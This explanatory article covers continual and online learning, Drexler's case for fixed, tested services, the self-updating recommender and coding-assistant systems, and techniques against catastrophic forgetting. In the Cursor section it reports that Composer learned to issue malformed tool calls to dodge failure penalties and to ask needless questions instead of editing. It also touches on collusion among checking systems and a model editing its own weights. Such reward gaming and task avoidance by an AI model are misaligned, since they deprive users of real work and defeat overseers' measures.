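# Continual and online learning systems, and whether self-updating services become agents

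## What is a self-updating service, and why was a service meant to stay fixed?

A neural network takes in numbers that represent text, an image or a sound, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, have billions of weights.

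A training program sets a network's weights automatically. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that error, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. The update is new w = old w − η × g, where g is the gradient (the slope of the error with respect to the weights) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions over enough examples, the network can do something useful.

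Deployment is the release of the trained network to users. The network can answer requests without changing its weights, and the weights usually stay as they were at the end of training. Engineers call such a model frozen. Continual learning is the study of systems that go on learning from a changing sequence of data while trying to keep what they learned before. Online learning is a narrower term for when updates happen: the learner updates after each example or small batch as it arrives, with no fixed training set. Either kind of learning can be done in a laboratory without causing concern, but when it happens in a system that people are already using, it becomes unclear whether that system is still the one its makers examined.

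### One coding assistant, four arrangements

Some coding assistants suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. The programmer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion. Those reactions, the surrounding code and what happens afterwards, such as the program running or crashing, make up the assistant's deployment stream. A deployment stream is the inputs, corrections and outcomes that a system meets in use. Suppose a popular software library renames one of its functions in March.

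A frozen assistant that suggests the old name in April will still suggest it in December, even after a thousand rejections. The advantage is that an engineer who gives it the same inputs under the same settings in December will see the same pattern of behaviour that the testers saw before release.

Under periodic retraining, the company collects the April rejections, cleans them up, trains a new version away from users, tests it and then swaps it in. Users might get the new function name in June. Each version stays frozen while they use it. If the new version fails its tests, the company doesn't release it, and if the tests miss a fault, the company can restore the old version.

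A third arrangement leaves the weights frozen and adds a written memory. The assistant saves a note that the project uses the new name, and the surrounding software inserts the note into the input next time. The correction takes effect within minutes. The output now depends on the weights, the request and the notes. Only the notes have changed, and an engineer can read them and delete a wrong line. Notes can only steer abilities that the weights already supply. They also make the service depend on its own history, even though the model inside it has not changed.

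In the last arrangement, the assistant updates its weights as people use it. When a user accepts a suggestion, similar suggestions become more likely, and when a user rejects one, they become less likely. The weights change in the same small steps as in training, but in response to users' reactions instead of prepared examples. By the evening, the assistant is suggesting the new function name to every user, along with anything else the day's reactions happened to reward, such as an insecure shortcut that programmers like because it runs at the first attempt. The same weights produce all the other suggestions, so those may have changed too, and nobody has tested that evening's version.

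Only the last of these is a self-updating service, meaning that its weights change from its deployment stream without a separate test and release of each change, however often the changes happen. A system that changed its weights once a week without checking each change would be self-updating, even though a company that retrained every hour and properly tested every version would still be doing periodic retraining.

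### Drexler's case for fixed releases

The word "service" comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to the picture then common in writing on AI safety, in which a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) pursues goals in the world and grows more capable by rewriting itself. A service performs a task for a client, typically delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Because some services could develop new ones, the services together could become as capable as the imagined AGI without any single system having to modify itself.

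The proposal depends on separating the ability to learn from the ability to perform tasks, both of which people call "intelligence". We call a child intelligent for how quickly she learns and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a brain injury. He can still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent. This separation is unusual in people but ordinary in software. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, the reward shapes the weights during training, and the finished system then does its job without receiving any. Each released version can therefore be "a fixed, stable software object".

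Drexler accepts that one system can both learn and act, but denies that the two must be combined. He objects to the tacit assumption that competent action involves learning. Anyone who assumes this also accepts a system that can change, and so may be unstable, without asking whether the task requires it.

He then argues that the separated arrangement usually works better. A process that writes new code to automatically replace the old can be called self-modification if the system is defined to include that process. But a developer can do better by gathering data from many running copies, training centrally with large resources, testing the upgrade and distributing it. He gives the example of self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a car that learned only from its own journeys could not have competed with cars that learned from the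 whole fleet's journeys.

With N copies in use, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the training cost per copy is 1/N of the total. Drexler adds that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular copy will ever encounter that error is at most about 1/N, because only one copy encounters it before they fix it.

This is a strong argument for pooling but a weaker one for fixed versions, because pooling doesn't require testing. A coding assistant in a data centre can update a single set of weights online for all its users, which gives it the benefit of every 1/N in the calculation but skips the test. The bound on errors also counts against waiting for a release, because it assumes that faults are corrected "promptly". Suppose 100,000 users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of running into some fault. About ten of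 them will meet it on the first day. If the correction has to wait thirty days for the next tested version, about 300 will meet it, which is 0.3 per cent of users rather than the 0.001 per cent given by the 1/N bound. Drexler therefore needs another reason for fixed releases, and the one he gives is safety.

### What the safety argument takes from fixity

Deep networks are opaque because people can inspect their weights but mostly can't interpret them. Drexler thinks it unwise to count on that changing, and looks for controls that work from outside the network. Developers can decide what information a system receives, how large it is, what it is trained to optimise and whether it may change. They can also limit what it retains from experience by returning it to a saved state. Most importantly, they can test it. Drexler writes that stable products made for a specific purpose lend themselves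 to extensive testing before release, and that well-tested components can go into new systems. When nobody can interpret the weights, the evidence about a system comes largely from its test results, and those results describe one particular set of weights.

Drexler also relies on fixity to answer the worry about collusion. He wants to use very capable question-answering systems without trusting any of them, by having some propose answers while others look for flaws. A familiar objection is that the systems might cooperate to deceive their users. Drexler replies, in part, that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another system's purpose. If the client applies fixed, memory-free copies to one problem after another, each decision is a one-off made without knowledge of the earlier ones, so no copy can reciprocate past cooperation.

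If the critics learn from every round, that protection is lost, because their weights now carry a trace of the previous round. A written memory also removes it, even if the weights are frozen. The systems won't necessarily collude. Drexler lists other conditions that hinder collusion, including large numbers of participants, opposed objectives and differences in what each one knows, and an update rule doesn't directly change any of these. But the reply is weaker without fixed parts.

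He also separates development from application for models that predict human approval, which he would like to use to check other systems' proposed actions. This separation can shield such a model from perverse feedback loops involving self-modification. If the model adjusted itself to the reactions it got, the standard it applies might slowly change.

Other parts of the safety case would still hold if a service learned while in use. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and this remains true if its weights change slightly between sentences. Drexler relies heavily on such bounded tasks, though he also warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

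OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. The report's separation of learning from competence has held up very well since then. A language model gets most of its ability from predicting stored text, without acting on anything, and can then serve millions of people with its weights frozen. The expectation that specialised systems would do specialised jobs has held up less well. Drexler later said he had not foreseen that one general technology would translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his abstract scheme still fitted the facts quite well, but conceded that so much ability in a single system significantly weakened his claim that a unified general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, without settling the matter.

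There is a consequence for fixity that seems to me-too-modest accounts of this change to miss.

Drexler had expected that optimising a system for one task, while penalising its use of computing resources, would remove its other abilities. A general language model sold as a translator keeps its other abilities. Its narrow role comes from its instructions, some further training and the product built around it. We can therefore infer less about what the model can do from the service's purpose, and assurance depends more on testing the model itself.

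### Opponents who do not wait for the next version

Some people want a service to fail. Attackers can plant malicious packages where a coding assistant is likely to recommend them, watch which ones it recommends, and adjust. If the assistant is frozen, they can keep trying until a trick works, then use it until the next release. Drexler accepts that competition in missile guidance and financial trading will push people to hand tactical decisions to machines, because machines react faster. But a frozen model can react in milliseconds and still react wrongly, so a service whose opponents keep changing their methods also needs to learn quickly.

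A fixed service may stop working once attackers have studied it. If it updates itself to keep up with them, it may no longer be the service that people tested. It would also learn from the attackers' behaviour, because they are among its users.

### Four limits that make up a service's scope

Whether a self-updating service is still "bounded" depends on the kind of bound. Drexler describes conventional objectives as bounded in purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side-effects. The table uses a different division, made for this reference, that splits a service's scope into its task, the actions available to it, the objective it is trained on (including that objective's time horizon) and its tested behaviour.

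| Limit | In the coding assistant | A change that moves this limit and can leave the others alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Completing code in an editor | The company also offers the same model for drafting contracts |
| Available actions | Showing text that the programmer may accept | The company lets the assistant run commands itself |
| Training objective and horizon | Acceptance of a suggestion within seconds | The training score becomes whether the programmer still subscribes in six months |
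| Tested behaviour | The error rates and refusals that testers recorded | One night of online updates shifts what the assistant suggests |

The first three limits, on task, permissions and objective, are mostly set outside the weights, in the product's terms, the software that grants permissions and the program that computes the training score. An online learner can change all its weights and still be a code-completion tool that may not run commands and learns only from whether the user accepts its next suggestion. Its operator could truthfully report that its task, permissions and objective were unchanged without knowing whether it now recommends insecure code. Conversely, giving a frozen assistant permission to run commands greatly expands what it can do, even though its weights stay the same.

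In practice, the limits depend on one another. Restricting an assistant to showing text limits it less if programmers run whatever it shows them. Drexler's argument relies heavily on the objective having a bounded horizon, because remote and long-term effects then add no value and optimisation does not favour them. He cites a troubling case, the chatbot XiaoIce, which was still learning when he wrote and whose training objectives included supportive emotional relationships with users and the longest possible conversations. A frozen model stops training on its objective before release, so testers can examine the result, but a self-updating service keeps training for as long as people use it, so a badly chosen objective keeps doing damage after testing ends.

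## Which systems already learn from their own deployment?

Recommendation and advertising systems have updated their weights from live user behaviour for years, some within minutes. The code editor Cursor now updates its models from users' reactions within hours. The makers of the best-known chatbots have announced nothing comparable. Their products save notes about a user, but a conversation affects the weights only if the company later trains a new version on it.

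### Recommenders that change within minutes

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, designed a system called Monolith for tasks such as ranking short videos and choosing advertisements. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Monolith* that the model should learn from new behaviour as soon as possible, because a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next.

Most of the weights in such a model sit in very large tables. Each user and each video has its own row of numbers, and a neural network combines the rows to estimate how likely a user is to click on a video. A few minutes of clicks change only a small share of the rows, so engineers can replace just those.

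Training starts on stored data and continues after release. Software logs each user action, matches it with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and sends the pair to the training machines as a new example. Some outcomes, such as a purchase, arrive days later, so the software keeps the unmatched records on disk. The training machines update their own copy of the model, and every few minutes they send the changed rows to the machines that serve users. Liu and colleagues estimate that sending 100,000 changed rows a minute, each with 1,024 numbers, would transfer about 400 megabytes a minute. The network that combines the rows changes more slowly, so the training machines send it only once a day, when traffic is lowest.

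A user who opens the app in the afternoon therefore gets rows from a few minutes ago combined with a network from the night before. Nobody could have tested that combination in advance, and Liu and colleagues describe no test between training and serving. Monolith, as they describe it, is a self-updating service.

To measure how delayed updates affect predictions, they took seven days of clicks from a public advertising dataset. They trained a model on the first five days, then continued training it on the other two in order, copying the new weights to the serving model at different intervals. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen ignored one. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.43 per cent. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66, every hour to 79.78 and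 every half-hour to 79.80. Most of the gain came from continuing to learn during the last two days, and updating every half-hour instead of every hour added very little.

In a live trial on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days, compared with about half a per cent in the offline test. Liu and colleagues don't report how often they refreshed the batch-trained comparison model. If it was weeks old, releasing a tested update each day might have captured much of the same gain.

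The Monolith team's experience with crashes also suggests that some delay is tolerable. Monolith saves a full copy of the training machines' weights once a day. With 1,000 machines and a 0.01 per cent chance of each failing on any day, one machine fails about every ten days, and its share of the model goes back to the previous day's state. For a service with 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day of feedback from about 15,000 of them. The team had expected to need more frequent copies but saw almost no loss of quality.

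### Cursor's two-hour and five-hour cycles

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. At the time, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

A simplified version of the reward is designed to make the model show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward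 also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

If π(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward, then the gradient of the average reward is the average of R × ∇ log π(a|s). This formula only works if the suggestions came from the model being updated. After each update, the old data come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to users to collect fresh data. Speed therefore matters to Cursor even when programmers' habits stay the same. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

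The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Composer, another of Cursor's models, edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they use a similar method on it. They collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, convert users' responses into rewards, and adjust all the weights. They then test the new checkpoint on several evaluations, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploy it if they find no significant loss of quality. The cycle takes about five hours.

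The reported gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. In trials comparing versions on live users, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response delays by 10.3 per cent.

Training also exposed two loopholes in the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer issues to read a file or run a command. The engineers had originally discarded examples with malformed calls, so a malformed call let Composer avoid the penalty for failing a task. Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting malformed calls as failures.

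The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also lets the model do nothing without a penalty, as its designers intended, but in Composer the same kind of incentive was drawing the model away from the job people used it for.

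Jackson and colleagues think live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because real users notice bad work while a simulated test only records a higher score. I would put more weight on their condition that the reward has to capture what users want. Programmers will notice if an assistant stops editing, but they may take months to notice an insecure shortcut.

Composer's updates are very frequent periodic releases. Each checkpoint is frozen while people use it and has to pass a test before it replaces the last one. The test has to be short because it shares a five-hour cycle with data collection and training. According to the published account, it includes checks for lost quality, but it is unclear whether these cover security. Tab is harder to classify because its weights also change in batches, but Jain describes no test before each rollout. If there is none,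 Tab is a self-updating service with a two-hour update cycle.

Cursor also still releases named versions. Composer 2.5, the subject of *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The fast cycle therefore adjusts a model that another company trained in the ordinary way.

Other companies sell this kind of training as a product. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an openly available model to their working applications, collect data on its performance and retrain it automatically. One customer, Harvey, uses the platform to train models in contract analysis. The founders compare the process to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but insist that people must keep control of the training.

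### Chatbots that keep notes

By contrast, developers freeze the weights of large general models when they deploy them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written around the start of 2026, explains of frontier models. When Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database of saved information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* also treats today's assistants as frozen over months of use.

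The products launched in the autumn of 2026 have longer memories. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark, which keep working after the user closes the application. Dots keep context across projects, and Muse can recall details about a user for later tasks. These accounts describe stored information and mention no change to the weights. No frontier laboratory has publicly claimed to have a system in general use that updates its weights from deployment, though one could exist, since laboratories keep many details of their training private.

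User feedback reaches frontier models more slowly, through periodic retraining. In 2025, ChatGPT became excessively flattering after OpenAI released a version trained partly on users' ratings.

### How far notes can replace changes to the weights

A company might not need to change a model's weights if giving the model notes worked equally well. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Some methods rewrote the text given to the model, some changed its weights, and some stored a compressed form of new material.

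In one test, the model was trained on three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. A method called GEPA leaves the weights alone and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best. It raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the instructions had been rewritten for biology. Freezing the weights evidently doesn't prevent forgetting if the instructions for one subject can be overwritten when the model learns the next. Only SDFT, which changes the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

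That pull was a handicap when facts changed. The researchers took four snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and separated the facts that had changed from those that had not. They scored answers by F1, which measures how well an answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It made smaller gains on the changed facts without these losses on the unchanged ones.

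GRPO then did badly at predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The outcome depends so weakly on the report that poor answers are often rewarded and good ones are not, so training can reinforce the poor answers. SDFT, which had damaged the model's knowledge of settled facts in the Wikipedia test, raised accuracy on later years from near 50 per cent to about 62 per cent.

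The researchers also tested longer jobs in Gmail, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. A playbook of written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40 per cent. The two models differ in size, so these figures don't show which method is better, but they show that experience written down as advice can help a great deal.

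The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might use its notes better. On the present evidence, notes suit corrections that someone can write down, such as a renamed function. They are a poorer substitute for practice across many subjects, where changing the weights preserved more of what the model had learned.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training changes weights faster than any of the commercial systems. In-place TTT, the version in the Berkeley comparison, takes small training steps on each input while the model is processing it, then resets the weights before the next one. In the Wikipedia test its scores stayed within a few points of the untrained model's, and in the share-price test it showed no measurable gain or loss. The resets prevent it from building up experience, but they also keep the service as testable as a frozen one, because every request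 starts from the same weights and follows the same update rule.

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, keeps its changes for longer. According to Transformer, a small memory network works alongside a large frozen one and updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends this to many parts of a network, with some changing quickly, some slowly and the deepest hardly at all. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope, a prototype built this way, predicted text more accurately than the standard kind of network behind today's chatbots. Hope and Titans also beat several rival designs at finding a detail buried in a long text. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thought the results had not solved forgetting, though spreading updates over different timescales could reduce it.

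In more recent Google research, a model makes lasting changes only while it is not in use, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While "awake", the model holds new information in temporary memory. During a "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, moves that information into newly added weights and practises on examples it has generated. An operator could use this pause to test the changed model before returning it to users.

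Some researchers have let models help train themselves. SEAL (self-adapting language models) has a model write its own training data and then trains the model on that data, so the change lasts beyond the current input. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct method from the University of Illinois and five other universities. In each session, a model was given its own 27 billion weights, a set of graded answers to practice math problems, and a workspace for writing code. It could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

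Eight reported sessions under one version of the procedure produced three submitted edits. The best raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another gained 4 points, and the half-point gain from the first session was too small to distinguish from chance. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every self-made version. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes make a useful change to its own weights when it has graded answers, but a deployed service seldom gets such clean feedback.

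### The forecasts for 2026

Researchers had disagreed sharply about how soon continual learning would reach the main models. Transformer traces the dispute to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

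Douglas's forecast looks wrong if "solved" means that a widely used general model learns lasting skills from its users by changing its weights. In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked his guests to suppose that superintelligence had failed to transform the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, who still counted continual learning among the unsolved problems, included it in his answer, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed. Both were explaining a hypothetical failure, so neither was predicting that the problem would last that long.

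Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, a company the two researchers founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but such agents are still the company's goal.

Amodei's claim is harder to judge, because he gave no date and a problem can be easier than it looks and still take more than a year to solve. Patel's claim has held up so far, though "the next few years" are not over. Composer is evidence against a broader version of Patel's pessimism, since it shows that a company can use people's reactions to improve a model's weights several times a day, at least for one kind of work with quick feedback.

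Transformer also reports a different view from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who had expected larger systems to become indistinguishable from human continual learners without a special solution. The autumn's persistent assistants suggest that companies are at least investing in memory and context, though remembering a user's details falls far short of learning a trade.

Laboratories may also be choosing not to release a self-updating frontier model, since they would have reasons to wait even if they knew how to update a model from every conversation. Goodhart told IBM that people trust AI partly because its weights stay the same, and that a continuously learning model might behave differently for different users. Transformer adds that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably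 weaken the effects of its original training over time.

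## Why does new learning damage old knowledge, and how far can this be prevented?

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, so an update that corrects one answer can spoil another. Even a model with two weights, which predicts w1x1 + w2x2 from inputs x1 and x2, can show how this happens.

Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should produce the prediction 2. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (1, 1). Task B has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should produce the prediction 0. With weights (1, 1), the model predicts 1 instead of 0. The second input is 0, so w2 doesn't affect the error and its gradient is zero. Training therefore lowers only w1, until the weights are (0, 1). The model now gets task B right, but its prediction for task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

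The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, so the model had enough capacity for both. But B's example contains no information about w2, and A's example was no longer in the training data.

The damage depends on how much the tasks overlap. If training minimises half the squared error, each step on task B changes the weights by −η × e × x_B, where e is the amount by which B's prediction is too high. The same step changes A's prediction by −η × e × (x_A · x_B). The dot product x_A · x_B multiplies the matching inputs and adds the results, so here it is 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. If the tasks used entirely different inputs, it would be 0, and training on B would not change A's predictions, but neither task could help the other. Because these tasks do overlap, a model that starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to predict 1 for the input (1, 0) is already halfway to the right answer on task A.

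*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar account for large language models, which have far more weights and many layers. It describes, layer by layer, how learning from one token changes another prediction. The paper finds that harmful interactions are either concentrated collisions or erosion that accumulates.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a network can sharply lose earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. They called this catastrophic interference, though researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, had already described a more general dilemma between stability, the ability to keep what has been learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn more. Freezing both weights at (1, 1) preserves task A perfectly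 but prevents the model from learning task B, while letting them move freely allows it to learn task B but damages its performance on task A.

This stability-plasticity tradeoff is a tendency of training methods, not a strict law, since nothing is lost at (0, 2). *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) supports this with a 25-million-weight language model that had to learn a new procedure without losing stored facts, or new facts without losing a procedure. How well a part of the network learned and how well old abilities survived its training depended on different aspects of that part's role. Choosing the right parts to train may therefore let the network learn well while losing little.

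### Rehearsing old examples

The simplest remedy, called replay, is to keep old examples and mix them with the new ones. For example, the two-weight model could train on both tasks together from (1, 1), with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first step, task B's example lowers w1 to 0.9. Task A's prediction is now 1.9, so its example begins to raise both weights while B's continues to lower w1. Training settles at (0, 2), the only weights with no error on either task.

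Replay works because training on old data penalizes changes that would damage what the model learned from it. It requires storage and repeated training. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the stored and replayed memories must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a modern language model goes through several rounds of training, so its developers must decide in what proportions to rehearse general knowledge, instruction-following and everything else. A company may also have no right to keep old data, such as a customer's private code.

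Some methods instead have the model write its own practice material. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current model generates text resembling what it learned earlier, and the new model trains on that text along with the new task's data. This avoids storing the original examples, but the generated text can't cover anything the copy has already forgotten.

A system can also use old examples to constrain an update without training on them. In the two-weight model, plain training on B lowers w1 and leaves w2 unchanged. Removing the part of that step that would change A's prediction leaves a step that raises w2 by exactly as much as it lowers w1. Following that direction from (1, 1) leads straight to (0, 2).

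*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a related use of old examples. The method starts with a few retained samples, has the frozen model generate similar inputs, and records its answers. It then scales down weight changes that would conflict with those answers. Across five language models, this preserved more old behaviour than simply training on the generated examples. Within the Qwen3 family, the method also recovered a larger share of the lost behaviour in larger models.

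### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, wanted to protect old tasks without keeping their data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), slows learning on the weights that mattered most to the old task. While training on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on task A. Fᵢ estimates how important that weight is to A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

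The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. After training on A, a probability distribution over the weights contains all the information A provides about them. That distribution is too complicated to compute for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights. Its width in each direction comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's predictions. They keep only the matrix's diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

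In the two-weight model, both inputs of task A are 1, so both weights are equally important and F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training minimises ½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)². The first two terms pull w1 towards 0 and 1 with equal force, so it stops at 0.5. Nothing pulls w2 away from 1. At (0.5, 1) the model now gets both tasks wrong, predicting 1.5 for task A, where the answer is 2, and 0.5 for task B, where the answer is 0.

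Changing the strength doesn't fix this:

| Strength λ | Final weights | Prediction for A (target 2) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1/9 | (0.1, 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The two errors always add up to 1, and λ only sets how that total is split between them. The diagonal captures A's dependence on w1 and on w2, but not that a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

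The full matrix contains that information. Its four entries are all 1, so the penalty becomes (λ/2)(w1 + w2 − 2)². At λ = 1 this is exactly the error on task A, so training finds the weights (0, 2), just as it would if it still had A's example. But for a model with a billion weights, the full matrix would have a billion billion entries, compared with a billion on the diagonal. In a deep network, even the full matrix would describe the old task accurately only near the old weights.

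The diagonal version does better when some weights matter much more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern. With plain training, the network quickly forgot earlier tasks. A penalty that protected all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC learned many such tasks in sequence with only a modest increase in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in a replication of the same title and added one with rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

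Kirkpatrick and colleagues then trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, returning to the same games at intervals. They capped each game's score at 1, which represented human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without protection, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, helped by a component that inferred which game was being played, a few weights reserved for each game, and short-term stores of recent play.

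### Copying the old model's answers

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. To reduce forgetting, developers keep a frozen copy of the old model and train the new model to match the copy's outputs while also learning the new task. How well this works depends on which inputs they use to compare the two models.

The old two-weight model, with weights (1, 1), predicts 2 for task A's input. If the developers kept that input but lost its target, they can use this prediction as the target, and training reaches (0, 2), just as replay does. If they have only task B's input, they can only use the old model's prediction for that input, which is 1, while the new task's target is 0. Weighting the two targets equally gives w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, the same unsatisfactory result as EWC at strength 1.

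*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a method called Learning without Forgetting, which works in this second way by distilling the old network's responses to the new task's data. In a large network, new inputs usually use many of the weights that old tasks relied on, so the old responses carry more information than they do in this tiny model. They still can't protect an ability that the new inputs never use. Distillation therefore generally needs a reservoir of data from each old task, as *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) notes. The developers also have to run the old model alongside the new one throughout training.

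### Giving each task its own weights

Developers can avoid interference altogether by freezing the old weights and adding a separate module for each new task. For task B, the module could subtract 1 from w1. The software would then use the weights (1, 1) for task A and (0, 1) for task B, and both answers would be right.

Storage then grows with the number of tasks, and the system has to choose a module for each request. That is easy if a customer selects "translate" from a menu but harder if every request arrives in the same chat window. Because the old weights are frozen, new learning also can't improve old abilities.

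In language models, the module is often a low-rank adapter (LoRA). It leaves a large table of weights unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that LoRA forgets less than ordinary training but also learns less, and they argue that small add-ons can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge. If developers train the same adapter on one task after another, the tasks interfere with each other there too.

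### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can lose the ability to acquire new knowledge, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Protecting old knowledge doesn't help such a network, and this loss can occur even when the old tasks no longer matter.

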